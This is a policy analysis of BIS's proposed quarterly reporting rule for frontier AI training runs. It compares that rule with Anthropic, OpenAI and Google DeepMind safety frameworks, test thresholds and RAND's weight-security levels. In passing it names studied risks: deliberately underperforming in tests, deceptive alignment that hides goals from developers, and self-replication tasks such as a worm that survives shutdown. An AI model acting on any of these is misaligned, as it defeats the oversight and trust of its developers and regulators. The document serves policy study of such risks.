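If the rule had been in force, a company that filed its only notice on 15 April 2025 would have owed quarterly affirmations from July 2025 through January 2027. The first filing date it could have skipped was 15 April 2027, two years after the notice.

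The draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. This mattered because the notice only had to identify an activity, and all information about model weights, security and red-teaming would come from the answers to those questions.

BIS was inconsistent about whether companies had to report training that had already started. One paragraph of the draft required a notice from anyone who "engages in" a covered run, but the paragraph on timing covered only activities planned for the six months after the notice. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register added activities from the quarter just ended. The difference could matter for a short run. A cluster at the reporting threshold could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so a company could decide on, start and finish a run between two notices. BIS evidently wanted such a run reported, but the timing paragraph alone did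 not require it.

A more serious gap was that BIS might never receive some test results. Suppose a company finished a run in June, red-teamed the model in August and had no other large run planned by 15 October. It would affirm that it had no applicable activities, and BIS would not send its questions, because those followed only from a notice of activities. BIS referred to "additions, updates, or changes" in its explanation but left those words out of the draft section. It could perhaps have got the results by asking the company to clarify earlier answers, and a leading developer would usually have another run planned. Requiring results for every covered model, whatever the company planned next, would have been safer.

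### Two training runs on the calendar

If a company has decided by 15 April to begin a training run on 1 September, it must include the run in its April notice, 139 days ahead. If BIS sends its questions on 22 April, the answers are due on 22 May. Even if the company has to resubmit one answer and clarify another, BIS should know how the company plans to protect the run well before training starts.

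Now suppose the company decides on 20 April to begin a run on 1 June. It has already filed its April notice, so BIS first hears of the run on 15 July, 44 days after it started. The answers are not due until 21 August. By then the company may have finished training, and attackers may have had weeks to exploit weak security and steal the weights.

MIRI (2024) proposed adding ad hoc reports. A company that unexpectedly decided to conduct a covered run missing from its last notice would have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week.

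| | Planned by 15 April, starts 1 September | Decided 20 April, starts 1 June | Same June run with an ad hoc notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS first hears | 15 April | 15 July | About 27 April |
| Warning before training | 139 days | None, 44 days late | 35 days |
| Answers due if BIS takes a week to send questions | 22 May | 21 August | 3 June |

Ad hoc notice would therefore have warned BIS before training began, but BIS would have had to send its questions within a few days to get answers in time. MIRI added that ad hoc reports might remove an incentive for developers to start risky runs just after filing a quarterly report, when their next notice would otherwise be almost three months away.

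Few companies would decide on so large a run in April and begin it in June, because they have to arrange the chips and data well in advance. A company is more likely to prepare a run for months and then claim it had not "planned" it on 15 April because its chief executive gave final approval five days later. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked BIS to define when a project counts as planned, mainly out of concern for start-ups with ideas they lacked the resources to carry out. A definition would have been at least as useful against claims based on late approval. BIS would also have needed one before introducing any ad hoc duty, which depends on knowing when the company made its decision. It could have tied the definition to an event that leaves a record, such as reserving computing time.

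### How often companies should report

BIS received only 50 comments by its 11 October deadline, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's client note *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Several came from trade associations that wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reporting only. CCIA, a computer and internet industry group, and SIIA (2024), a software and information industry group, would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions.

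Their main reason was the work involved, but they were also concerned about the government's workload. CCIA thought BIS would struggle to review so much information so quickly. SIIA feared that BIS would collect an overwhelming volume of data and get less value from it.

Less frequent notices would have made these delays much longer. With notices only in April and October, the run that began on 1 June would first have been reported on 15 October, 136 days after it started. With one notice each April, the delay would have been 318 days. The Chamber did not suggest extending the six-month horizon to compensate. If BIS had kept that horizon, an annual April notice could never have given warning of a run starting between mid-October and mid-April.

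By contrast, Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the quarterly schedule. MIRI also found it generally appropriate and considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient. It wanted BIS to keep the interval in proportion to the typical length of a large training run. This is sensible for the largest runs, but the biggest known data centre could now finish a run just over the threshold in about two days. BIS could not rely on any fixed schedule to learn of such a run before it ended.

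Several groups therefore wanted companies to report some events to BIS between the quarterly dates. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team just nine days to test a model before release. After the launch, the team reassessed the model and found it unsafe, though employees disagreed about why. Encode Justice warned that BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. The wait could have been longer, because companies would send details only when they answered BIS's questions. If a red team found something alarming on 16 April and BIS took a week to send its questions after the July notice, BIS might not receive the result until 21 August.

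Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask for information in the two weeks before or after a large training run, and in the two weeks before a model's public release. The pre-release window was the better idea, because it could have given officials test results before customers had the model. But the proposed rule did not require companies to report release dates, so BIS would have had to add that requirement in order to know when the two weeks began.

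Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, proposed that companies report within five days any major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The Future of Life Institute proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen abilities. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, also recommended ad hoc reports to capture rapid breakthroughs.

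These proposals let a company judge what counts as "major" or "unforeseen", so a developer could delay reporting a new ability by deciding that it was neither. The duty MIRI proposed, to report an unexpected training run, would have been easier to enforce because BIS could compare the date of the decision with the date of the notice.

### How much work the reports would take

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, the most BIS thought might qualify. CCIA said the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The Chamber reached a similar conclusion after surveying its members. It said a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the people who run computing infrastructure, build models, carry out red-teaming and forecast customers' demand for computing.

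BIS's figures imply an average of at least 333 hours per company, although the Chamber described 333 hours as BIS's maximum for each company. If only five companies had to report, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

For 15 companies, BIS's estimate works out to about 83 hours per quarterly report, or roughly one week's work for two people. That looks too low for a first report that draws on five or more teams. But none of the three associations offered its own figure, and the Center for AI Policy thought the costs were minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters.

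A rough calculation supports the Center. If the work took ten times as long as BIS expected and cost $200 an hour, each of 15 companies would spend about $670,000 a year. Training a model with 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A year of reporting would therefore cost a company less than 0.5% of the cost of one such run. A better objection is that the reports would take up the time of a few red-teamers and security specialists, whom a company can't easily replace.

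Any start-up that could pay for a reportable run would already have been very well funded, so SIIA's worry about the burden on emerging start-ups was unconvincing.

The associations were right that BIS had left some of the routine work unclear. The Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, and SIIA asked the same about models and clusters in continuous use. Under the draft section, the answer seems to be no, because a company acquires a cluster only once. But BIS wrote in its explanation that a company must keep filing for as long as it meets the reporting requirements. CCIA proposed that a company with no new developments simply affirm that it was still operating the model or cluster. BIS had already promised something close to this in its explanation and only needed to add it to the rule.

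BIS could also have separated the notice from the questionnaire. Companies would have sent a short notice whenever they planned a training run, answered the full questionnaire once a year, and submitted fresh test results for each new model. This would have warned officials earlier and reduced companies' paperwork.

### Sending and storing the answers

Under the draft, companies would send their notices by email. SIIA considered email a poor way to deliver sensitive information about AI models. It described the common practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, which offers little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. SIIA suggested a secure portal like the one software suppliers use to send security attestations to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

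The proposed rule required email only for notices and affirmations. BIS would later have told each company how to send its answers, so it could have used a portal for the most sensitive material without changing the rule. But even a notice could be worth stealing, since it might reveal a competitor's next training run.

Hinckley Allen doubted that the government could protect the data it collected, citing the recently revealed hacking campaigns Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated system that limited who could get in and what they could copy out. SIIA and CCIA also urged BIS to collect less. Collecting less would have been the surest protection, but it would also have left officials with less information if a developer's tests were poor.

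The three associations also raised the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports exempted, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule already barred officials from disclosing the reports in most circumstances. BIS could easily have stated this explicitly in the regulation, so that companies would not have to rely on their lawyers' reading of the Defense Production Act.

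MIRI agreed that the information needed protection but warned BIS not to use its sensitivity to justify weak oversight. It proposed three tiers of information. The strictest would cover secret training methods, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. Officials could share material in the middle tier, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, with the U.S. AI Safety Institute and other trusted bodies. The lowest tier would hold general information that could do little harm if leaked.

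IAPS went further on sharing: it wanted BIS to write criteria for passing safety information to other organisations, and to consider becoming a clearing house that sorted reports and sent them to whoever needed them. It also suggested tagging groups of reports on a particular issue so that a chosen organisation could receive them for a set period.

MIRI's tiers were the best of these proposals because they would have let biological experts read a red-team result without seeing where the weights were stored. The industry preferred to keep everything in one isolated system, which would have made theft harder but might also have kept the results from the few officials able to interpret them.

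### Employees and outside evaluators

All the information in a quarterly report would have come from the company. The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to give employees a separate confidential channel, because they are likely to notice a dangerous ability first and may fear retaliation if they raise it internally. It allowed that a company might leave out a concern without intending to deceive BIS. For example, two researchers might reasonably interpret the same test differently, and the company might report only the view that suited its plans.

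Palisade's version of this proposal was the most practical. Employees would write to the same address their employers used, and companies would have to affirm in their reports that they had told staff about this channel and that their non-disclosure agreements did not discourage anyone from using it. Ideally, Palisade wanted the law to protect employees who used the channel, but it accepted that BIS might be able to offer only anonymity.

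Sending employees' complaints to the same inbox as the companies' notices would have been a mistake, given SIIA's concerns about email. An employee who wrote from a traceable account could have been identified, and an intruder could have learned who had complained.

Palisade also proposed quarterly interviews with employees from several teams, whom BIS would choose from a company's staff list. BIS probably had the authority, since section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to take sworn testimony. Interviews would have suited the problem better than a hotline, because employees selected by BIS would not have had to decide to inform on their employer. But the interviewers would have needed to understand the work, and BIS was better equipped to study supply chains.

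IAPS wanted to open the voluntary channel to third parties as well as staff. Independent researchers could then have used it to report their findings, which the order did not cover.

### A chip registry

In the draft rule, BIS listed four topics for its questions, all about models, although the order also required reports on computing clusters. MIRI asked BIS to add clusters as a fifth topic. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have asked about clusters without this change.

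MIRI had a long list of its own questions, including ones about electricity use and supply contracts, sales of old hardware, and customers renting computing power below the reporting threshold. Such rentals might show that someone was splitting up a run to avoid reporting it. MIRI also wanted operators to explain how they would shut a cluster down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off.

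The Future of Life Institute's proposed registry would have recorded every cluster above the order's threshold and the individual chips in it. Chipmakers would have reported large purchases and identified the buyers, and American companies above the threshold would have reported any chips they resold. Cloud companies would have checked the identity of domestic customers renting substantial computing power and asked what they wanted it for.

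Within a year, chip sellers would also have to verify locations electronically. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This assumes that nobody has copied the secret key the chip uses to answer. The method could show that a chip was outside China, but not which data centre it was in. The Institute thought existing chips would need a firmware update at most. It proposed further security features within two years, such as preventing chips from running unauthorised software, but acknowledged that some of these measures might be outside BIS's powers under the order.

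The chipmakers' sales reports would have been the most useful part. Few buyers could acquire enough chips for a reportable cluster, so BIS would have had only a short list of sales to check. Tracking each chip through every resale would have been far more work. It would also have extended a rule for at most 15 companies to a whole market, which deserved a separate proposal and comment period.

### Open-source developers

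Mozilla asked what BIS would expect of an American who contributes in their free time to a large open-source AI project that eventually passes the threshold. The contributor might not know who started the project or what was planned for it, and would probably have no control over it. Mozilla feared that uncertainty about who had to report would discourage people from taking part. The Center for Data Innovation's submission (Omaar 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*) similarly argued that open-source projects often have no clear owner, and that centralised reporting would burden contributors who work informally and across borders.

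For the largest training runs, these concerns were overstated. The draft applied to a person "conducting" a run, which would not naturally describe a volunteer who had fixed some of the code. The organisation providing the 70 million chip-hours would also be easy to identify and able to report. BIS could have settled who had to report by assigning the duty to whoever supplied or controlled the computing power.

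Open-source developers had a better reason to worry about fine-tuning. The draft did not say whether BIS would add the computation used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. If it did, even a student at home who slightly adjusted a large enough open model would have had to notify BIS. CCIA asked BIS to list activities that did not count as training, and that list should have included light fine-tuning.

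Mozilla also suggested that BIS, which would be collecting details of cyber threats, share what it learned about vulnerabilities with AI companies and open-source developers. The government and the leading AI companies probably use much of the same open-source software, so this would have been a reasonable return for the reports, as long as BIS removed anything that identified a company.

### What the developers themselves said

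Few of the readily available comments come from the companies most likely to file reports. Bullock wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had commented without opposing mandatory reporting in principle, but their comments appear hard to find outside the official docket, as do any that Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon may have filed. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, submitted a comment in October (*Upload 2024_BIS-2024-0047_Response.pdf*, 2024).

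The trade associations' comments are the best available guide to the companies' views, though an association may state those views more strongly or more vaguely than its members would. SIIA's comment is particularly useful because it appears to draw on the January survey. It refers to the benchmarks that BIS collected to assess models' general performance. SIIA asked BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had put the right safeguards in place. SIIA also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators advise on risk but do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release.

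SIIA called for "refinements" to existing questions and complained about how some of them were framed, which suggests that at least one of its members had seen the survey, though SIIA did not say outright that all of these subjects were in it. BIS had probably asked in January 2024 about general benchmarks, outside evaluators and the conditions for a pause, none of which section 4.2 mentions.

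## How the reportable tests compared with developers' frameworks

Leading developers had already begun to promise, in their own safety frameworks, the pause in development that BIS seems to have asked about in its January 2024 survey. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) took effect on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, seven weeks after the signing, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

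At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks. Only these three had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Where the test areas matched

| Order's interim test area | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
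|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, starting with biology | CBRN | Biosecurity |
| Software vulnerabilities and exploits | Cyber misuse | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Using tools to influence events | No separate area | No separate area | No separate area |
| Self-replication | Autonomous replication | Part of model autonomy | Autonomy |
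| Not on the order's list | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same three weapons, persuasion, automated AI research | Automated AI research |

The reportable tests matched developers' frameworks most closely in biology. The companies tried to define how much help with biological threats would be too much. OpenAI would rate a model "medium" if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat. The rating would rise to "high" if the model did the same for someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Google DeepMind had one threshold for amateurs working with known threats and another for experts developing new ones. The order set no minimum level of help for a test to be reportable, so most biology tests under these frameworks would have produced something to report, even if the model did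 badly.

The order's test area for hacking started earlier in an attack, covering the discovery of vulnerabilities as well as the development of exploits. OpenAI left discovery out of its description of "low" risk because it reasoned that the harm comes from building and using an exploit. A model that found many flaws but could not turn them into attacks might have stayed at "low", though the company would still have had to report the test results to BIS. Google DeepMind's two cyber thresholds also concerned whole attacks. One covered automating simple attacks against poorly defended organisations, and the other covered helping an amateur carry out severe ones. The order's wording was better for early warning, because an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

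The reportable tests for self-replication matched Anthropic's framework less closely. Anthropic listed five example tasks. One required the model to write a worm that would spread to poorly protected machines and keep running after testers shut down the first one. Another was to add an administrator's page to Flask, a widely used tool for building websites. Anthropic included ordinary programming to measure the skills that come before full replication. A company could have reported the worm result to BIS and left out the Flask result as irrelevant, although Anthropic's threshold depended on the total across all tasks.

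OpenAI mentioned replication only at its highest level of autonomy, "critical", which described a model that could profitably survive and copy itself with minimal instruction. The lower levels were based on other skills, such as completing a freelance job. Google DeepMind set its threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

The order's phrase about using tools "to influence real or virtual events" has little in common with OpenAI's persuasion category, though it might sound similar. OpenAI defined persuasion as using model-generated content to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. A model can write a persuasive article without using tools. One of OpenAI's illustrative autonomy tests, in which a model tries to buy server space, fits the order's wording much better. Google DeepMind treated tool use as a general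 ability that mattered in all its risk areas, which seems the better approach, since a model might need tools to hack a bank or to copy itself.

The order's most serious omission was automated AI research. Google DeepMind set its lower threshold for this capability at a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Such a model could hasten every other danger on the list, but developers had no clear duty to report tests for this capability.

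The frameworks were also narrower because they covered only catastrophes. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The order set no minimum scale of harm for its four areas, so a model's success in a small fraud using a web browser might have been reportable even though it was far too minor for a framework to cover.

### When a company had to test

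The order's threshold of 10^26 operations determined which models companies had to report on, but section 4.2 did not specify when to test them. In July 2023 the same companies had promised to test before major public releases. Under the developers' frameworks, a company tests again whenever its models have grown by a set amount.

The companies measured that growth in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods. Roughly:

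effective compute = actual training compute × gain in efficiency from better methods

If better methods let a developer reach the same performance with half the operations, a run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind was aiming to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

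A developer scaling up from 10^24 to 10^26 operations without changing its methods would reach about six test points at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's, all before its models crossed the order's threshold.

The difference is even clearer for a developer that never trains a larger model. MIRI cited a rate of algorithmic progress that halves the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, runs of constant size would reach OpenAI's interval after eight months, Anthropic's after 16 and Google DeepMind's after about 21, even though the models would not have grown as measured by the order's threshold.

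Anthropic and Google DeepMind also wanted their tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger to appear. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level at one test and have four times as much effective compute at the next, which was still only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

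Google DeepMind also planned for a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, but it planned to test only after each sixfold increase. A model that narrowly missed the warning in one test could therefore have reached the danger level by the next, unless the quarterly fine-tuning tests caught it first or the warning tests were stricter than promised.

These calculations assume that a company can tell how far a test score is from real danger. The 15 October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the sixfold buffer because Anthropic judged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The month before,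 BIS had proposed quarterly reports without requiring new tests each quarter. Anthropic's experience suggests that many of these reports would have had few new results.

### What counted as worrying, and what had to follow

| | Worrying result | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Not defined | Describe any safety measures taken |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Pause training unless the next level's security measures are ready |
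| OpenAI, 2023 | "High" or "critical" in any area | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", judged with safeguards in place |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Passing an early warning test | Prepare a response plan; if safeguards are not ready, stop deployment or development, or add other protocols |

Anthropic set a cautious threshold for self-replication. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of success at every attempt. Its chance of passing a given task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five example tasks, enough to meet the threshold, is about 77%. If the company had reported only the average success rate to BIS, officials would have seen 10% and might not have realized that the model had probably met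 the threshold.

The companies were also clearer than the order about which version of a model to test. OpenAI planned to test each model with and without its safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic judged a model by its underlying abilities because anyone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also applied regardless of safeguards, but its clause on test results did not specify which version to report on. A company could have reported that its finished product refused every request for help with a pathogen, and officials would have learned little about what a thief could do with the weights.

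Anthropic made the strictest promise about what it would do if a model had already passed the next danger level during training. It would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Google DeepMind's promise was much weaker, since it could adopt "additional protocols" instead of stopping.

All three companies left themselves room to change their plans. Anthropic could replace a test it judged too conservative, and it foresaw that it could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. At OpenAI, an internal safety group would advise, but the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and only the board could overrule them.

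The frameworks therefore required much more than the order did, but companies could rewrite the frameworks and not the order. Wilfully refusing to report under the order was also a crime. BIS could have combined the strengths of both by asking every developer to state its own thresholds and report promptly when a model crossed one. Officials would then have known which results each company considered serious without having to set the thresholds themselves.

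### Three results under both systems

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic summarised a biology evaluation of a model similar to Claude 2, along with autonomy tests conducted with the Alignment Research Center. In both, the model fell below the level that required stronger safeguards. Anthropic could therefore keep training and selling its models, provided it maintained its existing protections and tested again on schedule.

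This model was almost certainly too small to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. If the order had covered it, Anthropic would have had to give BIS the biology results, any results on self-replication and a description of its safeguards. Anthropic had called the biology work red-teaming, so it could hardly have argued that the results fell outside the order's definition of red-teaming.

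BIS would have needed test scores, not only a verdict of "below the threshold", to see whether dangerous capabilities were increasing. Anthropic estimated that Claude 2 and similar models sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that people could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk significantly. A later model might do this far more often and still be judged below the threshold.

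OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" in its persuasion tests by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed release at that level. The order probably would not have required OpenAI to report the result, because persuasive writing was not one of the order's four areas.

On 7 August 2026, after Trump had revoked the order, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

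If OpenAI had rated a model "critical" under its 2023 framework, it would have needed safeguards that lowered the risk to "high" before developing the model further, and to "medium" before releasing it. The order would have required OpenAI to report the test results and describe its safeguards, but OpenAI could then have released the model.

Under the proposed quarterly rule, BIS might also have learned of the finding late. If BIS had sent questions on 22 July, a week after the July notice, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 21 August and could have included the finding. But if OpenAI had already answered by 6 August, its next answers might not have been due until 21 November, more than three months after it told the public.

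### Whether the order shaped the frameworks

Anthropic published its first policy 41 days before Biden signed the order, so it can't have been responding to the finished text. It may have been responding to what it expected governments to do. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It also cited the July 2023 commitments and thanked ARC Evals, now called METR. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said ARC's work on responsible scaling policies had inspired its approach.

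OpenAI had chosen its test areas before it finished its framework, which came after the order and so could more plausibly have copied from it. Its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit named cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication. The summit took place in the week Biden signed the order, so OpenAI had almost no time to copy from it. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI later gave the Senate a nearly identical list while the company was still writing its framework.

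The finished OpenAI document presents the framework as one way of meeting the July 2023 commitments and does not mention the order. Google DeepMind cited British government guidance, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the company's policy, does not mention the order either. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week. The summit probably explains the timing better than any BIS action. When Anthropic revised its policy that October, it cited the White House and Seoul commitments but not the order.

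This silence is only weak evidence, because a company's lawyers might prefer not to link a voluntary policy to a legal duty. The companies' choice of test areas is somewhat better evidence. If they had worked from the order's list, one would expect a separate category for the use of tools to influence events, but none of them had one. Tool use was also in the July commitments, so they do not seem to have copied that list either.

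The overlap between the order's tests and the developers' frameworks probably has a common origin. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all made the July commitments, and the order largely repeated the test areas in them. The companies may therefore have influenced the order's list at least as much as the order influenced theirs. BIS may also have borrowed from the frameworks when it wrote the January survey. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs by then, and the frameworks are an obvious source for the survey's question about pausing. No public document shows who borrowed from whom.

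The frameworks' influence on later law is clearer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that eleven more companies have adopted similar policies since Anthropic's first version, and that these policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### How the tested areas have changed

| Order's test area | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
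|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Covered | Two thresholds | Tracked | Tracked |
| Vulnerabilities and exploits | Covered | No separate threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| Using tools to influence events | No separate area | No separate threshold | No separate area | No separate area |
| Self-replication | Threshold | No separate threshold | Tracked | Under research |

Anthropic began moving away from the order's list while the order was still in force. Its October 2024 policy replaced the self-replication threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic put hacking under "ongoing assessment" without a threshold and left out persuasion, which it considered too poorly understood.

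Anthropic's framework also added a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by helping to achieve two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Its other thresholds cover automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It no longer has a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons.

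When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it also changed what it must do after a worrying test result. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, and would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Otherwise, it must mainly explain the risks, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. This is much closer to the order's request for a description of safety measures than Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was.

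Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is a fair defence of the change, but also a good argument for putting the important commitments into law.

OpenAI narrowed its list of tracked risks in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The third tracked category is AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists self-replication, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and nuclear and radiological risks as "research categories", for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI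 said it would handle persuasion outside the framework.

OpenAI had already tracked self-replication in 2023 as part of model autonomy, so its treatment in version 2.0 of the company's Preparedness Framework was closer to a demotion than to the new category Axios described. The blogger Zvi objected in a critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

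If the order had survived, companies would still have had to report the results of any self-replication tests they ran to BIS. But if a company stopped testing in an area, its reports on that area could have stopped too. The order's list would also still have omitted automated AI research, which both Anthropic and OpenAI now track. NIST's guidance could have corrected this if NIST had finished it.

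Some areas have returned in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Legal requirements may therefore have brought manipulation back into a formal framework a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

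In February 2025, Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to the second version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is the danger that a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and neither the first version nor the order's list of reportable tests included it. Google DeepMind sharpened its threshold definitions that September (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

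## How security and disclosure duties compared with developers' frameworks

Executive Order 14110 required developers to describe how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard for that protection. The developers' own frameworks set security targets, though the developers usually kept the details private. The order had developers report to officials in confidence, while in their frameworks they mainly promised to inform the public.

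### RAND's five security levels

A description of security is hard to judge on its own. A company that lists ten controls might be better protected than one that lists 40. A few months after BIS sent its survey, RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, published a scale that could have helped officials compare such descriptions. It has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop.

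RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. They then matched defences to each security level. A company needs all the defences of the lower levels before it can claim a higher one.

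| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that restricts copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
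| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 slow down theft. RAND estimates that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. An intruder could copy one terabyte over a 10 Gbit/s connection in about 13 minutes. If a device capped the output at one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 11.6 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to normal work.

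The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 defences would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard.

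MIRI, the nonprofit that commented on the proposed quarterly rule, suggested that companies could use RAND's levels to describe their security to BIS. This was a good idea, but a company that only wrote "SL3" would have been assessing its own security. BIS would also have needed the results of attempts to break in and a list of every place where the company kept a copy of the weights. As RAND points out, a thief can avoid a well-defended copy by stealing a less secure one.

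MIRI also wanted companies to report recent security incidents and near misses, which the order did not mention. The number of attempts matters because even good defences can fail eventually. If a developer faced 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### What the developers promised to protect against

Anthropic's October 2024 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. All of Anthropic's models were then under ASL-2, whose security requirements aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, much like RAND's SL2. The ASL-3 security standard, which was close to SL3, had to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not state hackers who targeted the company specifically.

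A model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security to meet the standard. If it couldn't meet the standard immediately, it could use an equally strong substitute, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, which the order did not require.

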